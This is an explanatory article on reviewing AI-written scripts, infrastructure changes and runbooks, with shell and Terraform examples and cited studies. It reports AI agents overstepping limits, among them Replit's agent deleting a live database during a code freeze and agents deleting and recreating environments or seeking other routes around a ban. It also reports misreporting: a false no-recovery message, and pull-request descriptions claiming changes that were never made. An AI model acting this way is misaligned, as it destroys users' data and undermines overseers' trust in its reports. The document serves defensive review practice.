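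Being liable for code also doesn't oblige anyone to read it. A manager might trust a month of successful trials more than a tired colleague's approval, and could be right. Seemann expects people to "play the odds", and compares them with drivers in Denmark. The authorities there approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026 but left the driver responsible for the car. People whose AI-generated code has worked for months may similarly stop checking it, though they are still responsible for what it does.

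### Amazon's two answers

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, similarly separated approval from responsibility in a mid-2026 interview with The Register. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he predicted that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an "okay" one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day and gradually stop after many false ones. This is an experienced engineer's judgement, and his reported remarks include no measurements of reviewers. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, adds that Amazon would benefit commercially if its customers let agents run without stopping for approval.

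Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which employee it acted for. If his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, Brandwine told The Register, "that's still my responsibility". Amazon also limits what each agent may do, with fixed bans on destructive actions and narrower permissions for each task. These limits matter because an agent can use a destructive method to carry out an ordinary request. Brandwine described agents that try to delete and recreate a database when asked to upgrade it.

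In October, Amazon published guidance for its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. In it, Terkowitz (2026) says it is best to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, whatever tools they use, and relies on their "strong ownership". Terkowitz calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", but says they have so far tended to rise along with better results. That is a sensible warning for anyone who treats the number of approvals as evidence of safety.

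Terkowitz also acknowledges that outcomes can take time to appear and are hard to trace to a cause. This weakens accountability as a substitute for review. If the administrator's script deletes audit records in March and an auditor asks for them in November, the administrator may be responsible for the loss, but holding her accountable won't restore the records.

Other parts of Amazon have added human approval. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, drawing on a Financial Times report, says that after a series of incidents, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon disputed how far AI was to blame, saying that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated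 internal wiki. Security guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also recommends that a person approve pull requests before AI-written code reaches production.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Brandwine was talking about people who approve a rapid series of agent actions, while someone reviewing a pull request has one finished change to check and can spend an hour on it. Still, a senior engineer who has to sign off every AI-assisted change from several colleagues could soon be in much the same position as the people Brandwine described.

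### How many changes to exempt

Critics of routine review propose two alternatives. Martin and Bouchery leave nearly all their agents' code unread and rely on automated checks, or increasingly on the agents themselves. Monperrus would keep human review for changes above a stated level of risk and let agents approve the rest.

Despite the title *The End of Code Review*, he would still reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. In his conclusion he adds changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given. The administrator's log script is one of these changes, because its safety depends on a rule about audit records that she never mentioned to the AI.

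Monperrus and the supporters of review therefore disagree mostly about how many changes to exempt. He says that agents can approve "the vast majority of commits" (recorded changes to the code), but gives no percentage and doesn't say where high risk begins. His examples of routine work are small features, bug fixes, updates to outside components and code restructuring. But few of the developers Rahman and colleagues surveyed would accept AI-restructured code on passing tests alone.

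The share of changes that can skip human review also depends on the organisation. A company that makes a mobile game may have few changes that Monperrus would have a person review, while an EU bank needs independent approval for even its smallest changes. Operations teams probably can't safely exempt as much of their work as programmers can, because they work directly on live systems and often have no automated tests for a one-off command.

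### A rule for sorting changes

A team that wants to exempt some drafts from review needs a rule that people can apply quickly. The example below uses reversibility, reach and novelty. Seemann's distinction between errors that people can and can't fix is a reason to include reversibility. Amazon's internal briefing supports including reach and novelty because, according to The Decoder, it described incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed novel uses of AI among the causes.

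| Question | Automated checks may be enough | A person reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Can the team undo the effects? | Yes, within minutes, by a method it has tested | No, or nobody is sure |
| What could it affect before someone stops it? | One internal system | Many systems, or customers |
| Has the team made this kind of change before? | Often, without trouble | Rarely or never |

A draft goes to a human reviewer if even one answer falls in the right-hand column. A corrected phone number on an internal help page would need only automated checks. A person would review a new timeout setting for all the company's web servers because, although the change is easy to reverse, it could cut off thousands of customers before it was reversed. A person would also review the log script, which does a familiar kind of job on a single server but deletes files permanently.

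Whether a change can be undone depends on its effects, which may outlast the change. A team can restore an old firewall setting in a minute, but it can't take back data that someone copied while the port was open.

### Judging the risk before anyone has read the draft

The obvious objection to any such rule is that someone has to answer its questions before anyone has read the draft. The person submitting the draft could answer them, but people in a hurry have a reason to answer "routine", and they may also believe it. For example, an administrator who has forgotten about the audit records would have no reason to call her log clean-up risky.

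Monperrus expects the reviewing agents to flag changes that are uncertain or high-risk. This would work for dangers that an agent can recognise, such as a change to the login system, but it works badly for missing facts. An agent without information about the audit folder could miss the problem both when it writes the script and when it rates the risk. Asking a second model wouldn't help if it lacked that information too.

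A simpler approach is to use a fixed list of triggers for human review. Any draft that contains a deletion command, or that changes files in certain folders, goes to a person. Claude Code already does something like this when it asks for permission to run `find` with `-delete`. Such a list applies the same way every time and requires no judgment about the draft, but it can only catch what people thought to include. Suppose the AI instead adds the line `maxage 30` to the settings of logrotate, a common tool for managing log files. Logrotate would then remove rotated logs older than 30 days. The audit records could disappear just as they would with the script, though the draft contains no deletion command.

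An imperfect rule for choosing which drafts people review may still be better than requiring them to read everything. Imagine 1,000 drafts, ten of which contain a serious error. If people read all of them and find 60% of the errors, they miss four. If the volume tires them and they find only 30%, they miss seven. Suppose instead that a rule sends them 200 drafts, which include only five of the ten serious errors. Reading carefully, they find three of the five, so seven errors are again missed, but with a fifth of the reading. Whether the rule is an improvement depends on how well it picks out dangerous drafts and how much attention people lose when they read everything.

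A team can check its rule by reading a random sample of the exempt drafts. This shows fairly quickly whether minor errors are common, but it is a poor way to find rare, serious ones. In the example, a sample of 40 from the 800 exempt drafts would contain 0.25 serious errors on average, so the team could draw several samples without finding one and wrongly conclude that the rule was working.

Restricting what a draft can do avoids some of this guesswork. If the account that runs the clean-up script has no permission to delete audit files, the files survive even if everyone has rated the script as safe. The system has to enforce the restriction, because Brandwine found that an agent told it may not delete a database looks for another way to do so. Somebody also has to know that the audit folder exists in order to protect it. A team that doesn't know which files matter can have its clean-up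 scripts move old logs to a holding area for a few months, which takes some disk space but makes the change reversible.

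## Scripts, commands and configuration changes

A careful reader can see some of the errors in a draft that a computer will execute. Others appear only in a dry run, and some are visible only to a person who knows the live system. The administrator's clean-up command is short, but it can contain all three kinds of error.

### A clean-up command that can lose its folder

Suppose she wants to clear old logs every night on several servers, which keep them in different places. She asks the AI for a version that takes the folder from a variable, a named value that she can set separately on each server. It writes:

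`find $LOG_DIR -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, first replaces `$LOG_DIR` with the variable's value, such as `/var/log/app`. Then `find` searches that folder as before, but `-type f` now limits it to ordinary files. Unlike the earlier version, this one doesn't require names ending in ".log", so only the choice of folder prevents it from matching other files.

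If LOG_DIR has no value, the command deletes every file older than 30 days in the current directory and prints no error. Most Linux servers use the GNU project's versions of the shell and `find`. GNU's *Word Splitting* explains that the shell drops an unquoted variable that has no value, so `find` receives no folder. GNU `find` then searches the current directory, according to its manual page, *find(1)*.

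For a nightly job, that folder is usually the home directory of the account that runs it. Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix-like systems, starts jobs there on Tribblix, according to that system's *CRONTAB(1)* manual, and the common Linux versions do the same. If the job runs under the administrator's own account, she could lose old scripts, notes and the key file that lets her log in. If it runs under the PostgreSQL database account on a Debian server, the home directory contains the database itself.

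### Why the test passes

The administrator tests the script in her terminal, and it deletes exactly the right files. LOG_DIR is set there because she defined it months ago in `.profile`, which the shell reads when she logs in. Cron doesn't read that file. On Linux, *crontab(5)* lists only a few variables that cron sets itself, such as the home directory and the account name. So when cron runs the script at two in the morning, the script lacks the folder path it had in the afternoon test.

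Even with the variable missing, a test on her Mac could mislead her into thinking the command is safe, because the macOS version of `find` stops with an error if it isn't given a folder.

The smallest repair is to put the variable in quotation marks. With `find "$LOG_DIR"`, a missing value reaches `find` as an empty string instead of disappearing. No folder has an empty name, so `find` prints an error and deletes nothing. The quotation marks also keep a folder name with a space in it from being split. But they don't help if the draft adds a slash, as in `"$LOG_DIR/"`, because a missing value then leaves only `/`, the top of the file system, and the command would run on the whole server.

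A stronger repair is `"${LOG_DIR:?}"`. If the variable is missing or empty, the shell prints an error and ends the script before `find` starts, according to GNU's *Shell Parameter Expansion*. Without the colon, an empty value gets through. Neither version catches a wrong value. If somebody has typed `/var` instead of `/var/log/app`, the variable isn't empty, so the deletion goes ahead.

The advice in the manual page for `find` is to test a command with `-print`, which lists the files, before adding `-delete`. The administrator did that with her first script. This time the test won't reveal the problem if she runs it in her terminal, because the variable has a value there and the list will be correct. She has to run the test from cron, as the real job will run. If she schedules the `-print` version for one night, cron will email her the output, provided the server can send mail. The file names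 will start with `./` and come from her home directory, so she should notice the mistake before she schedules the deletion.

An experienced reader of shell scripts would notice the missing quotation marks in seconds, without a dry run, but someone with less practice would see a tidy command with a sensible variable name. So a reviewer may miss an error even when it is visible in the text.

### When the dry run and the real run differ

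Now suppose the administrator remembers the audit folder and asks the AI to leave it out. A common way to do this is `-prune`, which keeps `find` out of a folder:

`find /var/log/app -path /var/log/app/audit -prune -o -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -print`

The list contains no audit files, so she replaces `-print` with `-delete`. But `-delete` also makes `find` process the contents of each folder before the folder itself, so that it can empty folders before removing them. `-prune` has no effect in that order, which means the exclusion she just tested no longer works.

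GNU `find` normally exits with an error when given this combination. But the error message includes a workaround, adding `-depth`, which lets the command run and delete the old audit logs. A person in a hurry might add it, and so might an agent that keeps fixing errors until the command runs. The manual page advises including `-depth` in the test run as well, which would have listed the audit files. A safer exclusion is `! -path '/var/log/app/audit/*'`, because it works the same way with `-print` and `-delete`.

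A dry run is therefore evidence about the real run only as far as the two share the same variables, account, machine and options.

### Sorting errors by how people can find them

| Where the error shows | Examples |
|---|---|
| In the text | `-delete` placed before the conditions, so that `find` tries to delete everything; a deletion that goes ahead even if the backup before it failed; permissions that let every account change a file |
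| In a realistic dry run | A variable that has no value under cron; a new setting that makes a tool replace a database instead of updating it |
| Only to someone who knows the live system | Audit records that the company must keep for a year; a firewall rule that looks unused but lets the payroll system through once a month |

The table suggests starting with errors in the text, since looking for them takes the least effort and can be partly automated. A dry run could come next. It takes longer, but its output needs less skill to interpret, because a list of files to be deleted is easier to judge than an expression full of options. Knowledge of the live system is the hardest to supply, but the dry run can help, since an administrator who has forgotten the audit folder may remember it when she sees "audit" in 40 file names.

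### Steps that are missing

Reviewers find it easier to judge a line that is there than to notice one that isn't. In Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer connects this with automation bias. His example is a missing error handler or test. He also points out that programmers who write a change themselves can't finish it without understanding the code, whereas a reviewer can approve an AI's change under the mistaken belief that they understand it. These are inferences from psychology, not measurements of people who review AI code, but the disk-space script shows how an omission can slip through:

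`tar -czf /backup/logs.tgz /var/log/app`
`find /var/log/app -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete`

The first line saves a compressed copy of the logs, and the second deletes the old ones. Both lines are correct, but a shell script normally carries on after a command fails, and this one is needed because the disk is nearly full. If `/backup` is on the same disk, the copy may fail for lack of space, and the script then deletes the only originals. The script works on a test machine with plenty of room. Joining the two commands with `&&` deletes the logs only if the backup command succeeds, although the administrator should still check that she can restore the copy.

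A reviewer can look for omissions by asking, after each line, what happens if it fails. Similarly, in *AI code quality*, Hall (2026) wants every pull request to include an explanation of what happens when dependencies are slow or unavailable, and of how the team would notice a bad change and reverse it. In his example, an agent makes a program retry a failed payment but leaves out the identifier that stops the payment company from charging the customer twice. The new lines look sensible, and the fault appears only when a first attempt succeeds but its confirmation gets lost.

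New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed technology leaders about such faults. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, the leaders rated AI code above their own staff's at review, yet a large majority of their organisations had a production failure tied to AI code within six months. The weak spots included unusual inputs and operations that run at the same time. The results suit New Relic's business, and the share of organisations with at least one failure is a poor guide to the failure rate per change. The survey still fits the backup example, where the error depends on a condition that the text doesn't show.

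### Permissions and targets

Reviewers can often spot excessive permissions easily, but may excuse them because they fix the immediate problem. Suppose an application can't write to its log folder, and the AI proposes `chmod -R 777 /var/log/app`. The application starts working at once because the command lets every account on the server read, change and delete everything in the folder. That includes the audit records, which are much weaker evidence once anyone could have altered them.

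Ordinary tests rarely catch permissions that are too broad, because they fail only when a missing permission breaks something. An AI agent that tries fixes until the tests pass could therefore settle on overly broad permissions. A reviewer who recognises file mode `777`, or a cloud access policy that allows the action `*` (all actions), can reject it from the text alone. Proposing the right permissions also requires knowing what the application needs to do and which account it uses.

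Reviewers can miss a wrong target when the command doesn't name it. For example, `psql -c 'DROP TABLE sessions'` deletes a table from a PostgreSQL database but doesn't specify which database. The connection details may come from variables in the terminal, so the same command can delete a disposable table on a test server or log out every customer in production. A reviewer can approve it for one system while the author runs it on another. Drafts are safer to review if the command itself names the server and database. A script can provide similar protection with a first line that prints the target and stops the script unless the target matches an expected name.

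### Package names that do not exist

Many scripts start by installing packages, which are ready-made software downloaded from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent package names. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) made the first large measurement of how often this happens. In 576,000 code samples from 16 models, on average at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

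If nobody has registered an invented name, the installation fails and the error is obvious. But an attacker can register the name first and fill the package with malicious code. This is called *slopsquatting*. The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested this with a harmless package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models repeatedly invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those may have come from automated systems that copy every new package, so fewer than 30,000 people may have installed it.

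Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the 2024 prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The latest version of the paper, from November, checks each name against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did no worse than two of the commercial ones. Smaller models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them tiny. The rate was 11.5% when the models could retrieve relevant information before answering.

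All these prompts were programming questions, and many operations scripts install nothing. Churilov's models also answered without tools, while an agent that can look up a package or try to install it will correct many of the package names it invents. The rate of invented packages in finished drafts from a current agent is therefore probably lower.

Each invented name also carries less risk than the rates suggest. If 3% of a team's 200 scripts contain an invented name, which is within the range Churilov found per answer, six scripts are affected. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, so in most months the invented packages in all six scripts would fail to install. But attackers can choose the names that models repeat most. All five models invented the same 104 names, and more than half of these differ by one character from the name of a real package. At least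 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed.

A reader is unlikely to recognise a false package name that is one character away from a familiar one. Spracklen and colleagues warned that checking that the package exists isn't enough either, because an attacker may already have created it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that people run on their own computers, and half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. One example is `pil`, which someone might install when they want the image library Pillow.

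Installing a package can run its code, so a trial installation is not a safe way to test it. Even `pip install --dry-run`, the Python installer's preview option, may have to run part of a package to find its dependencies. Before anyone installs a package, the reviewer should look at its page and check who publishes it, how old it is and whether the project's official documentation uses the same name. A team can avoid most of this work by letting its servers install only packages it has approved.

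Reviewers can also mistake a correct package name in an import for an invented one, and changing it could introduce an error. Python code may load a package under a different name from the one used to install it, so `import yaml` is correct although the package is called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted such names as inventions, and removing them was the largest correction to every model's total.

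### What a preview of infrastructure changes shows

Many teams describe the servers and networks they want in text files instead of setting them up by hand, and a tool such as Terraform creates or changes the real systems to match. AI can draft these files, and Terraform offers two checks before it changes any systems. `terraform validate` checks whether the files are consistent with each other and with the rules for each type of resource Terraform manages, such as a server or a database. `terraform plan` also compares the files with the existing systems and lists what it would create, change or destroy.

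Validation catches many AI errors without any human effort. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) divides errors in AI-written Terraform code into technical errors, which make the code invalid, and intent errors, where the code doesn't do what the request asked for. Wrong arguments (arguments are the named settings inside a resource) made up 63.1% of the technical errors. Most factual mistakes of this kind involved settings or resources that seem never to have existed in Terraform, much like invented package names. But an attacker can't register an invented setting the way they can a package name, so the tool rejects it.

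In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), two of the stronger models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, failed validation mostly because they referred to resources they had not defined. They attempted elaborate, secure designs but left out some of the connecting parts. Weaker models made mistakes in the basic structure of the code or used outdated syntax. A validation failure therefore doesn't mean the design is bad. Validation also doesn't check whether the code does what the team wanted, so the reviewer has to check that using the plan.

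The plan is most useful when a small edit has a large effect. Suppose the AI suggests encrypting an existing database on AWS and changes one setting:

`storage_encrypted = true`

Most reviewers would welcome that line. But AWS lets customers choose this setting only when they create a database, so Terraform can't switch it on for an existing one. The plan marks the database "must be replaced" and ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". If someone approves it, Terraform will delete the database and create an empty one, unless a safeguard such as deletion protection stops it. Any reviewer can see this in the plan, though an AWS specialist might know it from the text alone. It is safer to make an encrypted copy and move the application to it.

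The best place to start reading is the count of changes at the end of the plan. If the administrator expected one change and the plan shows 40 additions, it may be for the wrong environment, where none of her systems exist yet. If the plan would destroy anything she didn't ask to remove, she should find out why before reading further.

The plan leaves out a good deal:

- It doesn't show who uses a resource. The removal of a firewall rule takes up a few lines, whether or not the payroll system depends on it.
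- It covers only what this set of Terraform files manages. A server that a colleague set up by hand won't appear, even if the change cuts it off.
- Some values appear as "known after apply" because the cloud provider assigns them later, and Terraform hides passwords and other values marked as sensitive.
- It doesn't run the scripts that Terraform may start on a new server, so a reviewer has to read those separately.
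- The cloud provider can still refuse a change, for example because the account has reached a limit. Terraform doesn't automatically undo the steps it has already finished.

The systems may also change between the review and the release. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply that file later, so that the team carries out the actions the reviewer saw. If someone runs `terraform apply` without that file, Terraform creates a new plan, which may contain different actions from the ones reviewed. With the `-auto-approve` option, Terraform applies the new plan without prompting for approval.

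### An agent that emailed 50 colleagues

Published incidents are poor evidence of how many errors reviewers miss, because in most of them nobody had a chance to review the harmful step. They are better evidence of how that chance was lost, and of whether the damage came from the AI's mistake or from the access it had. Hall also cautions against blaming AI for every failure. The large AWS disruption of October 2025, for example, came from a fault in conventional automation.

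*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) gives a first-hand account of a small incident. Boonstra, a software engineer in the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud, asked an agent in Antigravity, a Google coding tool, to create a button. The agent could test its work in a web browser and was running in a mode that approves every action automatically, and it clicked the new button. The button was meant for an email agent, but Boonstra hadn't given that agent's address. The tool connected to an old email agent that had no safeguards on sending, and 50 colleagues received emails with invented content.

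Boonstra was the obvious person to check the click, but the automatic mode left no opportunity to do so. Reading the code for the button wouldn't have helped much, since the request was simple and the code may have been fine. The AI's error was guessing a target. The guess did harm because an abandoned system was still running and could send mail, and because the agent had access to real email addresses. Afterwards the team required a permission check before an agent uses any tool, replaced names and addresses in templates with placeholders, and removed the old agents. The last two measures would limit the damage even if nobody were watching.

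### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, but the agent deleted the live database (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then produced a false message that nobody could recover the data, although a backup existed. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin described the application as a demo, but it contained real data and he lost about 100 hours of work.

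Lemkin had tried to set up a review. According to SFist (2025), the agent had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". If it had obeyed, he would have seen a command to delete the database and almost certainly understood it. But the instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the system held the command for his approval. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities, and that a review works as a gate only if a rejection prevents execution.

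The agent made a serious error here, then misreported the chances of recovery. The first error was damaging because Replit was using one database for previews, tests and production, so a tool meant for development could reach live data. Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases automatically. The agent is no more likely to follow instructions after this change, but the same mistake should now destroy only test data.

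### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage

The third case is disputed. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of the company's 39 regions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours, citing a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, work on a problem without intervening. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year*, also citing the Financial Times, reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

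Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual action. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did.

The two accounts can both be true. Wrong permissions would explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion to solve the problem. A poor choice by the agent would have had no effect without those permissions. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have caused the same outage, though one who knew that customers were using the service would probably have looked for another solution first.

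The access error may also have let the agent bypass human review. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of press coverage, reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If so, two people should have had a chance to read a plan to delete a production environment, but neither did. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. That could mean a colleague approves the access itself, which would be a weaker check than reading each command the agent then runs.

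### Advice from an outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app had several outages, including one that kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon said that none of them involved AI-written code. In one of them, an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and updated its internal guidance.

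Amazon's reported rule that senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes may never have taken effect. Dave Treadwell, who is in charge of the shopping site's technology, reportedly listed it among planned safeguards in an internal email. But Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon denied requiring such approval, and Amazon said in its own statement that reports of new approval rules were false. The email may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, or one that applied more narrowly than the coverage suggested. Either way, the episode is weak evidence that Amazon responded to AI errors by adding human review.

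A senior engineer's sign-off might not have prevented the incident. The engineer who followed the advice was the first person who could have checked it, and the error wasn't in any code. A colleague who knew how the system currently worked could have rejected the advice, but one who checked it against the wiki would probably have found that the two agreed.

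## Documentation, runbooks and incident diagnoses

The outdated page in Amazon's wiki contained no code that a test could have rejected, and the same is true of most documentation, runbooks and diagnoses. They have no effect until somebody acts on them, which may be months after the review. That person usually assumes that whoever approved the text checked it.

### A failover runbook with two steps in the wrong order

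Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a database on two servers. The *primary* accepts all new orders, and the *standby* continually copies them so that it can take over if the primary fails, a switch known as *failover*. The team asks an AI for a failover runbook, and the draft has four steps:

1. Confirm that the monitoring system can't reach the primary.
2. Promote the standby, so that it starts accepting orders.
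3. Point the shop's applications at the standby.
4. Isolate the old primary by cutting its network connections.

This works if the primary has crashed. But monitoring can also lose contact with a healthy server, for example when a network switch between them fails. The primary is still taking orders, so from step 2 until step 4 the shop has two servers accepting writes, which database engineers call *split brain*. Some applications save orders on the old server while others use the new one, and both servers may give order number 50,001 to different customers. Neither server has all the orders, so someone has to merge the two sets by hand.

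Isolating the old primary before promoting the standby prevents this, though it may stop orders for a minute or two longer. The runbook also has to cover what staff should do if they can't isolate the old primary. Usually they should call a specialist and not promote the standby.

The draft's steps are in the wrong order, though each one belongs in a failover and every sentence is clear. The table shows who would probably notice this fault and two others that the draft might have.

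| Fault | Proofreader | Database specialist | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standby is "db2" in one step and "db3" in another | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the wrong name leads nowhere |
| Promotion comes before isolation | No | Probably | Only if the old primary is still running |
| On-call staff lack permission to promote the standby | No | Perhaps not | Yes, if one of them does the rehearsal |

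The specialist is the reviewer most likely to catch the wrong order, but she could still miss it. She would isolate the old server without being told, so she may read the page as a reminder of what she knows rather than as instructions someone else will follow literally at three in the morning.

A rehearsal can also miss that the steps are in the wrong sequence. If the team simulates the failure in the simplest way, by switching off the primary, the draft will pass because a server without power can't accept orders. To catch the mistake, the team has to leave the primary running and cut its connection to the monitoring system. It can then try to save a test order on each server after step 2, and both will accept it.

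### Errors in AI-written documentation

The best recent figures on how often an AI makes false statements about a system come from chat replies, not from documentation. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) analysed the development of a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude had written in full. Two AI models, one of them from a competing company, checked about 3,900 statements from Claude's replies against the code, the project's history and other evidence. About 94% of simple factual statements, such as how many tests had passed, were right, as were about 90% of explanations of how existing code worked. Between a fifth and a quarter of the replies contained at least one error. A human researcher rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with at least 93% in every category.

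In one reply, Claude wrote that the program called four functions "millions of times". It had counted the calls itself half a minute earlier, and the highest count was 296,681. Nobody could find that error just by reading the sentence carefully. If a page of documentation had the same error rate as the simple facts, about one in 20 of its statements would be wrong. The rate might be lower, because an agent can check a page before submitting it, or higher, because the page's author may know less about the system. Leith studied a single project, so the figures are only a rough guide.

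Software can easily find some errors, such as invented names. *DocAgent* (2025) describes a check that extracts every function, class and other component mentioned in AI-written documentation and looks for it in the code base. But invented names may be a small part of the problem. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined what coding agents claimed while working on programming tasks, and only 11.3% of the confirmed false claims referred to the wrong object. Mostly the agents named real parts of the program but got their behaviour wrong, which a reviewer has to trace the code to notice. The failover draft would also pass a check of names, since both servers exist.

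Omissions are even harder to catch. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, 2026) reports that, in an exploratory look at 80 AI summaries of bug reports, about 48% lacked information and 12% included something invented. A reviewer can compare a summary with the original report, but a new runbook often has no original, so the reviewer has to know what should be there.

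People also write inaccurate documentation. According to *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), an automatic classifier judged 15% of human-written code comments inconsistent with the code, compared with at most 4% of comments by six language models. The comparison probably favors the models, because they worked from the current code, whereas some of the human comments may have been accurate until someone changed the code. In *ReFEree* (2026), however, human checkers rarely found factual errors in 183 developer-written function descriptions. So an AI-written comment may well be more accurate than the one it replaces, at least when it is first written.

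Descriptions of changes matter more directly to review, because people use them to decide what to look at. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and flagged 1.7% whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code. The true share is probably higher, because the method found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. The flagged rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also sorted 432 faulty descriptions by hand. The most common fault, found in 45% of them, was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made. Another 22% understated how much had changed, which is worse for a reviewer who uses the description to decide how carefully to read.

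*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports the more reassuring finding that agents' descriptions are generally close to their changes. But it measures similarity in wording and meaning, so "isolate the primary after promotion" and "isolate the primary before promotion" would also score as very similar, even though they reverse the order of the steps.

Few studies show what human reviewers do with AI-written documentation. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) found 119 files in which a person made the next edit after an agent. In 41 of them, that person deleted nothing. The text may have been good, or the person may have been working on another part of the file and never read it. The researchers counted edited lines, not errors, so they couldn't tell which. None of these studies measured a detection rate for documentation, and the rates from code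 review are a poor substitute because code reviewers can run tests, which readers of prose usually can't do.

Correct pages also go out of date. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that 63.2% of 29,669 AI pull requests changed code without updating any documentation, though many of those changes won't have needed an update. Agents may even be better than people at updating documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found documentation changes in 41.5% of cases and describes that as high compared with how often people maintain comments. Still, when a file changed without its documentation, the chance that someone documented it within 90 days was 24%, compared with 48% for files whose documentation had changed with them. A reviewer approving a change is therefore in a good position to ask which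 pages it makes out of date.

### Reviewing a runbook by using it

*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses records of past incidents to write troubleshooting guides, which are similar to runbooks. To prevent invented commands, the system can include only commands that an engineer typed, character for character, during one of those incidents. Of the 26 Microsoft engineers who rated the guides, 61.5% gave good marks for clarity, 42.3% for factual accuracy and 23.1% for completeness. With so few raters, the true figure for completeness could be anywhere from 11% to 42%. But the order of the three scores is what one would expect if the guides were fluent but missing steps, so reviewers shouldn't assume that a clear guide is complete.

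Commands copied exactly may still be out of date or in the wrong order. Someone who pieced together the failover page from old incident comments could use two genuine commands and still promote the standby first. Human authors leave things out too. In an internal Microsoft study that Unnikrishnan and colleagues cite, the most common problem with existing guides was missing information (32%), while incorrect instructions made up 11%.

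A rehearsal is the most direct way to find missing steps. It needs a test copy of the system and someone who might be on call but didn't write the runbook. A colleague creates the fault the runbook is meant for, and the person follows the text literally. The colleague notes each time the person hesitates or does something from memory that isn't in the runbook, because each probably indicates a gap in the text. Afterwards they check the state of the whole system, because the shop may be taking orders again but still have two primaries.

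A rehearsal that takes two people three hours at $80 an hour each costs $480. That's too much for a page about resetting passwords, but cheap for a failover, where a mistake may mean several days of merging orders. A team that can't afford a full rehearsal can talk through the steps together, asking after each one what state every server is in. This would expose the two primaries, but not a missing permission.

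An agent could do some of this work by running every runbook on test servers each week, which no team would have the patience to do. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system succeeded about 94% of the time at carrying out existing troubleshooting guides, using GPT-4.1, now an old model. But a capable agent may also work around a bad instruction and finish the job, so the team should ask it to list every departure from the text as well as report the result.

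Checking a draft against the live system takes less effort than a rehearsal and finds different errors. The reviewer checks that each name, file path, permission and contact in the draft exists and matches its description. A script can do much of this every night, but it won't detect steps that are in the wrong order.

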